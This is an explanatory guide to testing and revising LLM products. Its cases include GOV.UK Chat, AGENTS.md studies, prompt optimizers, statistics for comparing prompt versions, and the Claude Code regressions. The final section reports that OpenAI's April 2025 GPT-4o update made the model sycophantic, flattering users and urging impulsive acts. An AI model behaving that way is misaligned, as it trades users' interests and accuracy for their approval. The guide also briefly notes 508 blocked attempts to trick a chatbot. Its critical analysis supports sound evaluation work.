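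Replies take 10.7 seconds on average. GDS chose accuracy over speed, although people in its tests were more satisfied when it simulated faster replies. Showing the first words while the model is still writing would help, but would require redesigning some of the guardrails, which currently check the reply before the user sees any of it.

In the pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and the guardrails also stopped all of these. That is encouraging, but the count would miss any attempt that nobody detected.

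### An outside test

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British organization that publishes tax guidance, asked the chatbot a range of common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers:

| Question | LITRG's verdict |
|---|---|
| Does someone with £5,000 in bank interest need to file a tax return? | Correct and comprehensive |
| Is capital gains tax due on a house given to a sister? | Wrong. The chatbot said no tax would arise, but it can |
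| Does someone with a £33,000 pension have to give back the winter fuel payment? | Potentially misleading. The chatbot said no, but the answer depends on total income |

LITRG concluded that the chatbot's accuracy on tax seemed lower than 90%, but gave no score and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than GDS's. The results are compatible with the official figure, which is an average across all topics, since accuracy could be lower on tax and higher on simpler subjects. Tax is among the subjects people ask about most, so GDS could usefully publish accuracy by topic.

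The two faulty answers probably had different causes. The winter fuel reply linked to the correct guidance and mentioned the income threshold further down, so the system had apparently retrieved the right page and the fault was in how the model used it. An outsider can't tell what went wrong in the answer about the house without seeing the trace. Retrieval might have supplied guidance on gifts to a husband or wife, which are usually exempt, instead of gifts to other relatives.

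A fact may also be missing from the source documents. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* notes that the chatbot doesn't use the manuals of HMRC, the tax authority. If a rule appears only in a manual, GDS would have to add it to the sources or have the chatbot say it can't answer.

### Revising one instruction

LITRG worried that people would read only the first line of the winter fuel reply. An instruction to answer immediately could produce a first line like that one. Both instructions below and the second reply are invented, and GDS's actual prompt may be different.

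| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer the user's question in the first sentence. | Answer in the first sentence if the user has given every fact that the answer depends on. Otherwise, start by saying what it depends on. |
| Start of the reply | "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." | "That depends on your total taxable income, not just your pension. If the total is over £35,000, you may have to pay it back." |

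The team should test the new instruction on questions where it should change the reply and others where it shouldn't. Someone who says a £33,000 pension is their only income should still get a direct "no". Someone who asks for a filing deadline should get the date. If the chatbot now starts every reply with "that depends", the revision has fixed one fault but introduced another.

A narrower instruction, such as "When asked about winter fuel payments, mention total income", would have fixed the same reply. But it would not help with a question about child benefit or SNAP savings, where the answer also depends on something the user hasn't mentioned.

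### Why rules added case by case can conflict

GDS does not make changes aimed at single queries. Its chatbot covers a very wide range of topics, so every improvement has to work consistently across all of them. A team that patched each bad answer separately would never finish, and could do well on its own test questions without improving the answers to similar ones.

Patches can also conflict. Someone adds "Keep replies under 80 words" after seeing a reply that doesn't fit on a phone screen. A month later a reply leaves out an exception, and a colleague adds "List every exception". Each rule is sensible and fixes the problem that prompted it. Then a user asks about a benefit with nine exceptions, and the model can't follow both rules. It may leave out exceptions in some replies and exceed the word limit in others.

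The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. With *n* rules there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 rules make 45 pairs and 40 rules make 780. Most pairs will never conflict, but nobody will check all 780. Before adding a rule, the team should look for an existing one to reword, and state which rule takes priority if two might conflict. If the team also records the trace behind each rule, anyone who later wants to delete the rule can see what to test.

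GDS's policy suits a product that covers hundreds of thousands of pages, but it is too strict for some others. An assistant for a single apartment building could reasonably have a line saying the building offers only in-person tours. A narrow block also makes sense when a reply could seriously hurt someone and a general fix will take weeks.

### Editing the documents a product answers from

Correcting a source document can fix the answers to many differently worded questions at once. GOV.UK Chat's search index updates whenever someone publishes or changes a page, so a content designer can change the chatbot's answers without editing the prompt.

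A page that is clear to readers may be unclear in retrieved passages, because retrieval often passes the model only part of the page. If a benefits manual says "The limit is higher for these households", and the previous section explains which households, the passage is unclear without that section. "The savings limit is $4,500 for households with an elderly or disabled member" is clear on its own.

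The file format of source documents may also matter. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) ran 72,000 automated tests on 24 combinations of models and search components and flagged 21,633 failures. Real PDFs led to substantially more failures than documents generated for the test, though the two sets probably differed in content as well as format. The grader's precision was 80.6%, so about one in five flagged failures may have been a false alarm. Still, a team whose main source is a PDF, like the manual the Indiana chatbot uses, should check that tables and footnotes are converted to text correctly.

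An AI summary can be wrong even when the official page is correct. *How we’re preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) describes a Google AI summary about setting up a charity that gave fees of £40 by post and £13 online, while the official guidance on incorporating a company listed £124 and £100. Britain's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) could make its page clearer, but it couldn't change how Google's system retrieved or summarized it.

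### Files that instruct coding agents

Software teams also write instructions for coding agents, usually in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), these files commonly describe a project's architecture, development rules and testing. The agent loads the file at the start of a session and keeps it in its prompt throughout. The agent can also write the first version after inspecting the project.

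More than 60,000 public projects have such files, but the evidence that they help is mixed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), the largest of three controlled studies from that year, tested four agents on 438 programming tasks. Compared with having no file, files written by a model lowered success rates by 0.5 points on one set of tasks and 2 points on the other, while files written by developers raised them by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The model-written files raised costs by 20–23%, and the developers' files by about 19%.

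The agents did use the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when the file didn't. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the extra cost. Project overviews, which developers of these agents often recommend, didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest including only requirements that aren't documented elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions.

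In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex agent on 124 small code changes, with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the agent wrote less, but total token use didn't change significantly. The researchers checked 50 results for obvious failures but didn't otherwise measure whether the code was correct, so the study doesn't show whether the file improved the quality of the agent's work.

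In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks with no context file, with the full file, or with reference pages that the agent could look up. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 runs without the file and 25 of 45 with it, while Codex passed 30 of 51 without it and 29 of 51 with it. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agents failed because of programming mistakes or poor design choices, and no fact in the file would have helped. However, Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks, so a modest benefit is still possible.

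One line in a file did seem useful, a warning that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per task on average, down from 3.7 without it, and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri noticed this only afterward, in five tasks, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But it fits the advice from Gloaguen and colleagues, because without the warning the agent could have learned how long the tests took only by waiting for them.

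These studies mostly measured whether the code worked. A team may also write a file so that agents follow its conventions, and success rates don't show whether the agents do. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) turned instructions from real projects into automatic checks. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others never.

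Agents also follow outdated instructions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarizes the experiment in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026). In that experiment, Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated file in about 90% of choices unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. A developer who changes how the project works therefore has to update the file at the same time.

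Rules that an agent must never break shouldn't depend on an instruction file alone. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. Even 88.3% is too low for a rule such as "never delete customer data", which a team should enforce by not giving the agent permission to delete that data.

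### Automatic prompt revision

Software can now suggest revisions to prompts or search for better ones by itself. *PROTEA* (Kawamura, Waki and Tateno, 2026) describes a Sony tool of the same name for products in which several model calls pass work to one another. It helps a developer find the faulty step and revise its prompt. Teams often have a reference answer only for the final reply, so PROTEA works backward from it and has a model draft what each earlier step should have produced. A model grader compares these drafts with the actual outputs and marks each step as pass, warning or fail. PROTEA then suggests a new prompt for the step the developer selects, shows it next to the old one for editing, and reruns all the tests.

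Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 83.9% in a five-step system that inspects company documents after developers used a diagnostic tool to help revise its prompts. People wrote and approved the revisions, so the result doesn't show what automatic revision can do alone. The study didn't compare these developers with others working without the tool. The team also seems to have revised and measured the system on the same few dozen documents, so the gain on new ones may be smaller.

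PROTEA can also run without human involvement. In a small trial on five systems with deliberately minimal prompts, four improved. The trial used one question per system and compared the best of three rounds with the average of three runs of the original, which favors the revised version. The fifth system, which solved math word problems, didn't improve. Its scoring gave almost no credit for any wrong answer, so PROTEA couldn't use the scores to identify revisions that brought answers closer to correct.

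GEPA, a leading optimizer, searches for better prompts automatically (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, *GEPA*, 2025). It first runs the current prompt on a small batch of examples. A model then reads the traces, scores and any written feedback, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps the new version only if it does better on the same batch, then scores it on a larger set. It picks the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one example, instead of always taking the overall leader, so that it keeps prompts that handle an unusual case well but are mediocre on average. The paper reports an overall gain of 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, the best earlier optimizer.

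They publish one prompt before and after revision. It is used to write the second query in a system that answers questions needing two searches. The original was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The revised prompt is about a page long. It includes an explanation that the first search usually covers only part of the question, and an instruction to look for the missing part instead of rephrasing the original question. This is the kind of general lesson GDS wants. But the prompt also includes an example about the population of Madeira, which probably came from a training question. An optimizer can add special cases to a prompt over time, as people do. To guard against this, PROTEA rejects prompts that directly copy test questions.

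People still have to supply the examples, the scoring rule and, ideally, comments on what was wrong. The optimizer improves whatever the scoring rule rewards. If the grader for winter fuel questions checks only that the reply mentions the £35,000 threshold, a prompt that produces "No" in the first line and the threshold in the fourth gets full marks. A better prompt also can't supply a rule missing from the documents, and it could make matters worse by encouraging the model to answer anyway.

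Someone also has to read the new prompt before release, because it may include a policy choice that nobody meant to leave to the optimizer. For example, GOV.UK Chat doesn't give advice. If reviewers give helpful answers high scores, advice might raise the score, and an optimizer could then produce a prompt that tells the model to give it.

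## How can a team tell whether a revision helped?

A new prompt can read better than the old one and still make the product worse, as happened with Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributes weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

### Three changes to Claude Code

| Change | Live | Purpose | What went wrong |
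|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort (how long the model thinks) from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits, since the screen sometimes seemed frozen | Users found Claude Code less intelligent, and most kept the default |
| Cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had acted |
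| Told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final replies, unless the task needed more detail | April 16 to 20 | Shorter output from Opus 4.7, a wordy new model | Coding quality fell |

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days. The third went live six days after Anthropic fixed the second. Because each affected different users at different times, together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

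Before the first of three quality problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster, but the company misjudged whether its users would prefer intelligence or speed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore too harsh about that problem when it concludes that internal testing caught none of the three. Testing did miss another of the problems, a bug that got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers trying to reproduce it, who needed more than a week to find the cause.

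Anthropic tested the prompt line internally for several weeks and saw no drop on the evaluations it ran. But repeating the same tests for weeks doesn't cover more kinds of work. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and ran more ablations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately removed the line.

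Anthropic doesn't report how many cases that evaluation had, or whether 3% means percentage points. The original tests may have lacked the right kind of task or had too few cases to reveal a small drop. The drop could also be due to chance, since testing many lines separately makes a false alarm likely, just as comparing many groups of users does. But it appeared in two models, which makes chance less likely, and removing the line had little downside, so Anthropic was right not to wait for stronger evidence.

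User complaints started in early March, but at first Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. If a product gets about 200 complaints a week, the number will often vary by 28 in either direction even when nothing changes. A fault that doubles complaints from 5% of users would add only 10. Traces can reveal more than a count of complaints. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude Code had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first.

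Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to keep testing what each line of the prompt does. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model. Anthropic will also give any change that might make Claude Code less intelligent a trial period and release it gradually.

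### A prompt that helps one task and hurts another

Commey tested whether general-purpose improvements to a prompt help with every task. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, were given 30 cases for each of three tasks. They had to extract data as JSON (a strict format that other programs can read), answer questions from supplied documents with citations, and follow formatting instructions. Commey ran each case once with each of five prompts. The table leaves out one prompt, which added a short instruction and never changed a score by more than two cases.

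| Model and task (cases passed, of 30) | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full new system prompt | Guidance that kept the task's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, documents | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, documents | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

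With the generic rules, Qwen gained 18 cases on extraction but lost 17 on document questions. Its total over the three tasks fell from 50 to 48 out of 90, so a team that looked only at the total would have seen almost no change.

The gains on extraction were large partly because the original prompt often produced JSON wrapped in explanations or formatting marks, which counted as failures. The document test looked for citation marks and expected words without checking whether the source supported each claim. Many cases were variations on a template, and newer, larger models may be less sensitive to prompt changes. The experiment therefore shows that a sensible-looking addition to a prompt can do serious damage, but not how often that happens in commercial products.

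Some of the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. With one run per case, Llama's drop from 19 to 16 on document questions is too small to be statistically significant, no matter which individual results changed. Qwen's drop from 26 to 9 is significant even under the least favorable assumption about which results changed.

### Comparing versions case by case

A team should run both versions of its product on the same cases and record which results changed. Suppose the Indiana SNAP chatbot's team tries a new prompt on 200 questions:

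| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt passes | 138 | 12 | 150 |
| Old prompt fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

The pass rate rises from 75% to 79% because the new prompt fixes 20 failures and breaks 12 answers that used to pass. The other 168 cases don't help show which prompt is better, because both prompts got the same result on them.

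McNemar's exact test uses only the 32 cases that changed. If the prompts were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often 32 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(32, 0) + C(32, 1) + … + C(32, 12)] / 2³² ≈ 0.22

Here C(32, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 32 cases. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time, so the test gives little reason to believe that the new prompt is better. With 32 changed cases, reaching the usual 5% level would take at least 23 fixes and no more than 9 breaks, a gain of 7 points.

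The same 4-point gain would be much stronger evidence if the new prompt had fixed eight cases and broken none, because p would then be about 0.008. The team therefore needs both counts, not just the difference between them. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports tests of automatic prompt revision in which one set of revisions fixed 31 answers out of 393 and broke 23, a net gain of eight.

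A p-value of 0.22 doesn't show that the prompts are equally good either. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −1.5 to +9.5 points. If the new prompt has another advantage, such as costing less, and the team decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 2 points, this result is good enough to adopt it. If the team needs a real improvement to justify the change, the result is inconclusive. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends writing down the smallest difference that would change the decision before running the test.

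Someone also needs to read the 12 answers that the revision broke. If one of them now tells an eligible widow not to apply, the team shouldn't release the prompt, even if the overall improvement is statistically significant.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the team wants to be able to detect a fall from 80% to 77%. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. If it tests each version on a separate sample, the number of cases needed in each is:

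*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. The total is almost 5,900 cases, which is far more than most teams have.

Running both versions on the same cases usually takes fewer, because some questions are easy for both versions and others are hard for both. With separate samples, one version may happen to get more of the easy ones. With paired cases, that can't happen, and the formula becomes:

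*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of cases that change − 0.03²) / 0.03²

If the result changes in about 17% of cases, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results, the team needs roughly 1,470 cases. If it changes in only 5%, the team needs about 430. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of cases needed if the two versions' results are unrelated, but that is unlikely for two versions of the same product. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the number of cases needed by a median factor of 2.15.

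Kotawala also warns that common sample-size calculators can lead teams to test too few cases. In an example with pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the comparison required 1,028 paired cases. Three of the five tools and formulas checked led to about half that number after the usual adjustment for pairing.

Commey suggests testing each version on 400 to 600 cases to detect a 5-point difference. That range is reasonable when both versions are tested on the same cases and their results have a correlation of 0.5, which would require about 550 cases. It is too small when each version is tested on a separate sample, because detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would then require about 1,090 cases per version.

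If a team tests both versions on the same 200 cases and 16% of the results change, it has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a 3-point fall. The smallest difference it could detect 80% of the time is about 8 points, by the formula in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026). A small test set is still useful early on, when revisions often have large effects. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple cases taken from real failures.

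### When the same prompt gives different results

Setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero doesn't fully prevent its answers from varying.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They ran the whole benchmark ten times for each setup without changing anything, and each setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, until one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run put its fix in the wrong place, and the second solved the problem.

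At the typical level of variation in that study, a team needs about nine runs of each version to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures apply to that benchmark and those models, so a team has to measure the variation in its own product.

Jarmak describes an apparent improvement that came from one unusually bad run and disappeared with repeated runs. One setup of a coding tool scored 0.054 higher than another on a family of five tasks, mainly because of a 0.300 lead on one of them. After three runs of each setup, the overall lead was 0.0035, and the two had identical scores on that task.

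Running 200 questions five times gives a better estimate of how the chatbot handles those questions, but it doesn't show how the chatbot handles others. The team should therefore average the five runs of each question into one score before comparing versions, because McNemar's test would treat the 1,000 results as 1,000 different questions. Averaged scores aren't simple passes and fails, so the team needs a test for numerical differences, such as a paired t-test.

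It also helps to run the old version twice and count how many results change. If 10 of 200 results change with the same prompt, the revision may not have caused some of the 12 "broken" answers. Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on 42 cases and saw one result change, compared with ten after a revision in a similar experiment. The team has to repeat every case with both versions, because rerunning only the new prompt's failures gives the new prompt another attempt that the old one didn't get.

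The grader can also give the same output different scores. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), researchers regraded the same saved runs three times, and the scores varied about as much as they did across repeated runs. A team can measure how much of the variation comes from the grader by regrading saved answers, which requires no new runs.

### Regression suites

A regression suite is a set of cases that the product already handles well, which the team reruns after every change. Anthropic recommends keeping it separate from the harder tests used to improve a product. The product should pass the regression suite almost every time, and a harder test can move into the suite once the product passes it reliably. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* adds that the team responsible for a serious failure in live use should always write a permanent test for it.

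Husain and Shankar advise running a test less often once every version passes it. That makes sense for slow or expensive tests, but quick, inexpensive ones are worth running as often as before, because a failure stands out after a long record of passes. If a revision breaks 3% of answers, the damage would be lost in the noise of an overall score, but a suite of 50 cases has a 78% chance of containing at least one broken answer, assuming its cases are as likely to break as any others. A few reruns will then show whether the failure is real.

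The suite should also include cases where the behavior being tested would be wrong. Anthropic's tests for web search in its chatbot included both questions that needed a search and questions the model could answer without one. A team that tests only the first kind may end up with a chatbot that searches for almost everything.

### Overfitting to the test cases

When a team keeps revising a prompt against the same cases, the score can rise because some revisions fit details of those cases and others score well by luck. Suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts, each with a true pass rate of 80%, on the same 50 cases. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the highest-scoring one would get about 86% on average, even though it is no better than the others.

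The remedy is to hold out some cases and use them only to check the finished revision. Mitra and Mahmud had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models on five benchmarks. In the 17 runs that returned a revised prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the cases used to choose the prompt and 5.2 points on held-out cases. Of the 12 runs that improved on the first set, three got worse on the held-out cases.

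For one legal task, accuracy on the selection cases rose from 76% to 96%, while the number of correct answers on held-out questions went from 35 to 36 out of 49. In a separate trial on the same task, accuracy on the test questions was 73.4% when GPT-5 hadn't seen them and 95.3% when it had.

Very small tuning sets are especially unreliable. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied on 24 tuning cases but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out ones. Larger sets may help. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) found that different prompts agreed about as well on 150 held-out hospital notes as on the 150 used to refine prompts, but it did not measure whether their answers were right.

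Similar questions should stay on the same side of the split. If ten versions of the savings question are in the tuning set and an eleventh is held out, the eleventh won't show how the chatbot handles unfamiliar questions. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) avoided this by tuning a prompt on 24 tasks and testing it on 500 others with no topics in common. The average score still rose from 0.702 to 0.781, though the gain was smaller than on the tuning tasks.

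As with rubrics and graders, the team needs new held-out cases once it has used the old ones to guide revisions. A regression suite is meant for repeated use, so the team shouldn't report its pass rate as an estimate of how often the product gives good answers.

### When the underlying model changes

A revision that helped with one model may not help with its replacement. In Commey's experiment, the generic rules sharply lowered Qwen's score on document questions but not Llama's. The word limits in Claude Code were meant for Opus 4.7, but they also affected two older models.

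Average accuracy can rise after a model update while some individual answers get worse. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study of hosted models that detect toxic comments, by Ma, Yang and Kästner. In 87.9% of the cases where an update improved overall accuracy, some previously correct predictions became wrong.

A team should therefore use a fixed model version if its provider offers one, and rerun all its tests before switching. It should test the new model with the existing prompt before revising the prompt. Running the tests on a schedule will catch some changes that the provider doesn't announce, but the results also vary from run to run. On Hacker News, a discussion site, a co-author of the coding benchmark SWE-bench criticized a public tracker of Claude Code that apparently ran 50 tasks once a day. The co-author recommended running 300 tasks 5 to 10 times a day and averaging the results.

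### Gradual release and rollback

Even a large test set will miss problems that appear only in live use, so a team can release a new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users and increase that share in steps, while the rest keep the old version. Comparing the two groups over the same days helps the team avoid mistaking the effects of a busy week or a change in the benefits rules for an effect of the revision.

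Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a week and 5% of them use the new version. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 would appear about five times in the first week. One that affects one in 1,000 would have only a 39% chance of appearing in the first week, and a 63% chance of appearing within two weeks. Some faults also take time to appear. A one-hour trial of Claude Code could not have revealed a bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour.

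Small declines are harder to catch during a gradual release because the two groups of users ask different questions, so the team can't compare the old and new versions' answers to the same questions. Gradual release limits how many people a serious failure can affect, but it doesn't replace testing beforehand.

A team can roll back to the previous version quickly only if it has kept the old prompt, documents, settings and model version together, and has decided in advance what would trigger a rollback. Anthropic removed the word limits after four days but kept the lower reasoning effort for 34 days, partly because it first tried to make the setting easier for users to find.

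After a rollback, the team should check live traces to confirm that the old version is back. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user found the brevity instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, though this is unconfirmed. Rollback also doesn't correct what people have already been told. If a chatbot has given users the wrong savings limit, the team may need to contact them.

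### One change at a time?

Van der Maden and colleagues advise teams to change one thing at a time. In the Claude Code case, two faulty changes were live at once and each affected different users, so it was hard to tell which change was causing which complaint. A team that changes its prompt, model and search settings together may see the product improve without realizing that one of the three changes made it worse.

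Product teams have good reasons to resist testing every edit separately. If each edit needs its own test and a two-week trial, a team with ten edits waiting will take 20 weeks to release them all, while users put up with faults the team already knows how to fix. Testing each edit alone can also miss interactions. Anthropic says the word limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so a test of that line in a different prompt might have found nothing wrong.

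Testing every combination would reveal such interactions, but the number of versions doubles with each change, so ten changes make 1,024 versions. Jarmak thinks a series of single-factor comparisons is usually enough to find the first mistaken claim about a component, and would use combined tests when the budget allows.

For most teams, a reasonable compromise is to test small, easily reversed edits as a group. If the group passes, the team releases it without knowing what each edit contributed. If the group fails, the team can test half of the edits, then keep halving whichever half contains the fault. This finds one bad edit among eight in three rounds, provided that the edit causes harm by itself and the harm is large enough for the tests to detect. If the harm comes from a combination of edits, both halves may pass, and the team has to remove edits from the full group one at a time.

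A team should test and release changes to the model, to safety instructions or to how the product remembers a conversation separately, because they can affect every reply and their failures may be hard to notice or undo. An urgent correction shouldn't wait for other edits. If the chatbot is giving out last year's savings limit, the team should fix the document that day and run the regression suite.

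## What do users' reactions and outcomes show that reviewers' scores do not?

Reviewers, model graders and regression suites all check responses against criteria the team wrote. Once a version is live, users' reactions can reveal faults that the criteria leave out, and their later outcomes can show whether the responses helped them. These kinds of evidence can conflict. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users in its trial seemed to like, and had to withdraw it within days.

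### What each signal can detect

| Signal | Who supplies it | What it can detect | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The minority of users who click | Replies that obviously failed or annoyed someone | Users can't mark down errors they don't notice, and may reward flattery |
| Complaints | Users upset enough to write | Serious or unexpected faults, in the user's own words | Many people who get a bad answer just leave |
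| Rephrased questions | Anyone who tries again | Misunderstood questions and missing details | A wrong answer that sounds complete gives no reason to ask again |
| Abandonment | Anyone who stops partway | Slow, confusing or irrelevant replies | The user may have left with the answer |
| Return visits | Users who come back | Whether people find the product worth using again | They may be back because the last answer didn't work |
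| A/B tests | Two randomly chosen groups | Whether a change caused a difference in any of the signals above | A higher score on a misleading signal is still misleading |

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has unusually detailed data on how ratings compare with behavior. Its clinicians use AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks their notes and decisions during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians rated 12.5% of the tool's 155,450 responses, and that 94.5% of those ratings were positive. Because the rest were unrated, clinicians could have approved of anywhere from 12% to 99% of all responses.

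The ratings also didn't show whether clinicians acted on the advice. About 87% of ratings in the first two weeks were positive. Yet at the start of the rollout, clinicians with the tool left its most serious alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts.

Behavioral signals cover more users than ratings do, but they are harder to interpret. The apartment hunter who was promised a nonexistent virtual tour didn't rephrase the question or leave, because the answer was what they wanted.

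A behavioral measure can even rank worse care above better care. Penda phoned patients eight days after a visit and asked whether they had sought care elsewhere. Among patients whose medicines were all appropriate, according to physicians who reviewed the records, 12.3% had, compared with 7.9% of those given inappropriate medicines. A clinic that counted not going elsewhere as a success would therefore have scored the inappropriate prescriptions higher. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge care partly by whether they get the medicine they feel they need. However, they ran this analysis after seeing the data, and the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

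An A/B test can show that a change affected one of these signals, but it doesn't make the signal more meaningful. People testing GOV.UK Chat were more satisfied when replies seemed to arrive faster, so an A/B test of satisfaction could favor a quick version over a more accurate one.

For most teams, the best use of these signals is to choose which traces to read.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

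Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, much more sycophantic. The new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting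 sycophancy.

A small weight on approval can do this. Suppose a user describes a plan to quit their job and put their savings into a friend's business.

| Reply | Main signal | Users' approval | Score with main signal only | Score with 20% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Calls the plan brave | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Training on the main signal alone favors the reply about risks. Giving user approval 20% of the weight, and the main signal the other 80%, is enough to favor the flattering reply instead. Users rate the reply moments after reading it, long before they find out whether the business fails. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

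This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment. OpenAI has not published an ablation, such as results from a version trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that data contributed.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations of math, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off.

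None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, hadn't become part of the launch process. Ordinary test questions, such as math problems, are also unlikely to reveal sycophancy because they don't involve a user who hopes for a particular answer. A test for sycophancy needs a user with something at stake. For example, a team could present the same flawed business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, then check whether the model criticizes it more mildly when it is the user's.

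The A/B test couldn't make up for this gap. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly tested the update on the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just trained it to get. OpenAI could expect a good result whether or not the replies had become more useful.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between favorable numbers and a few testers' unease. It launched the update, which it now says was the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

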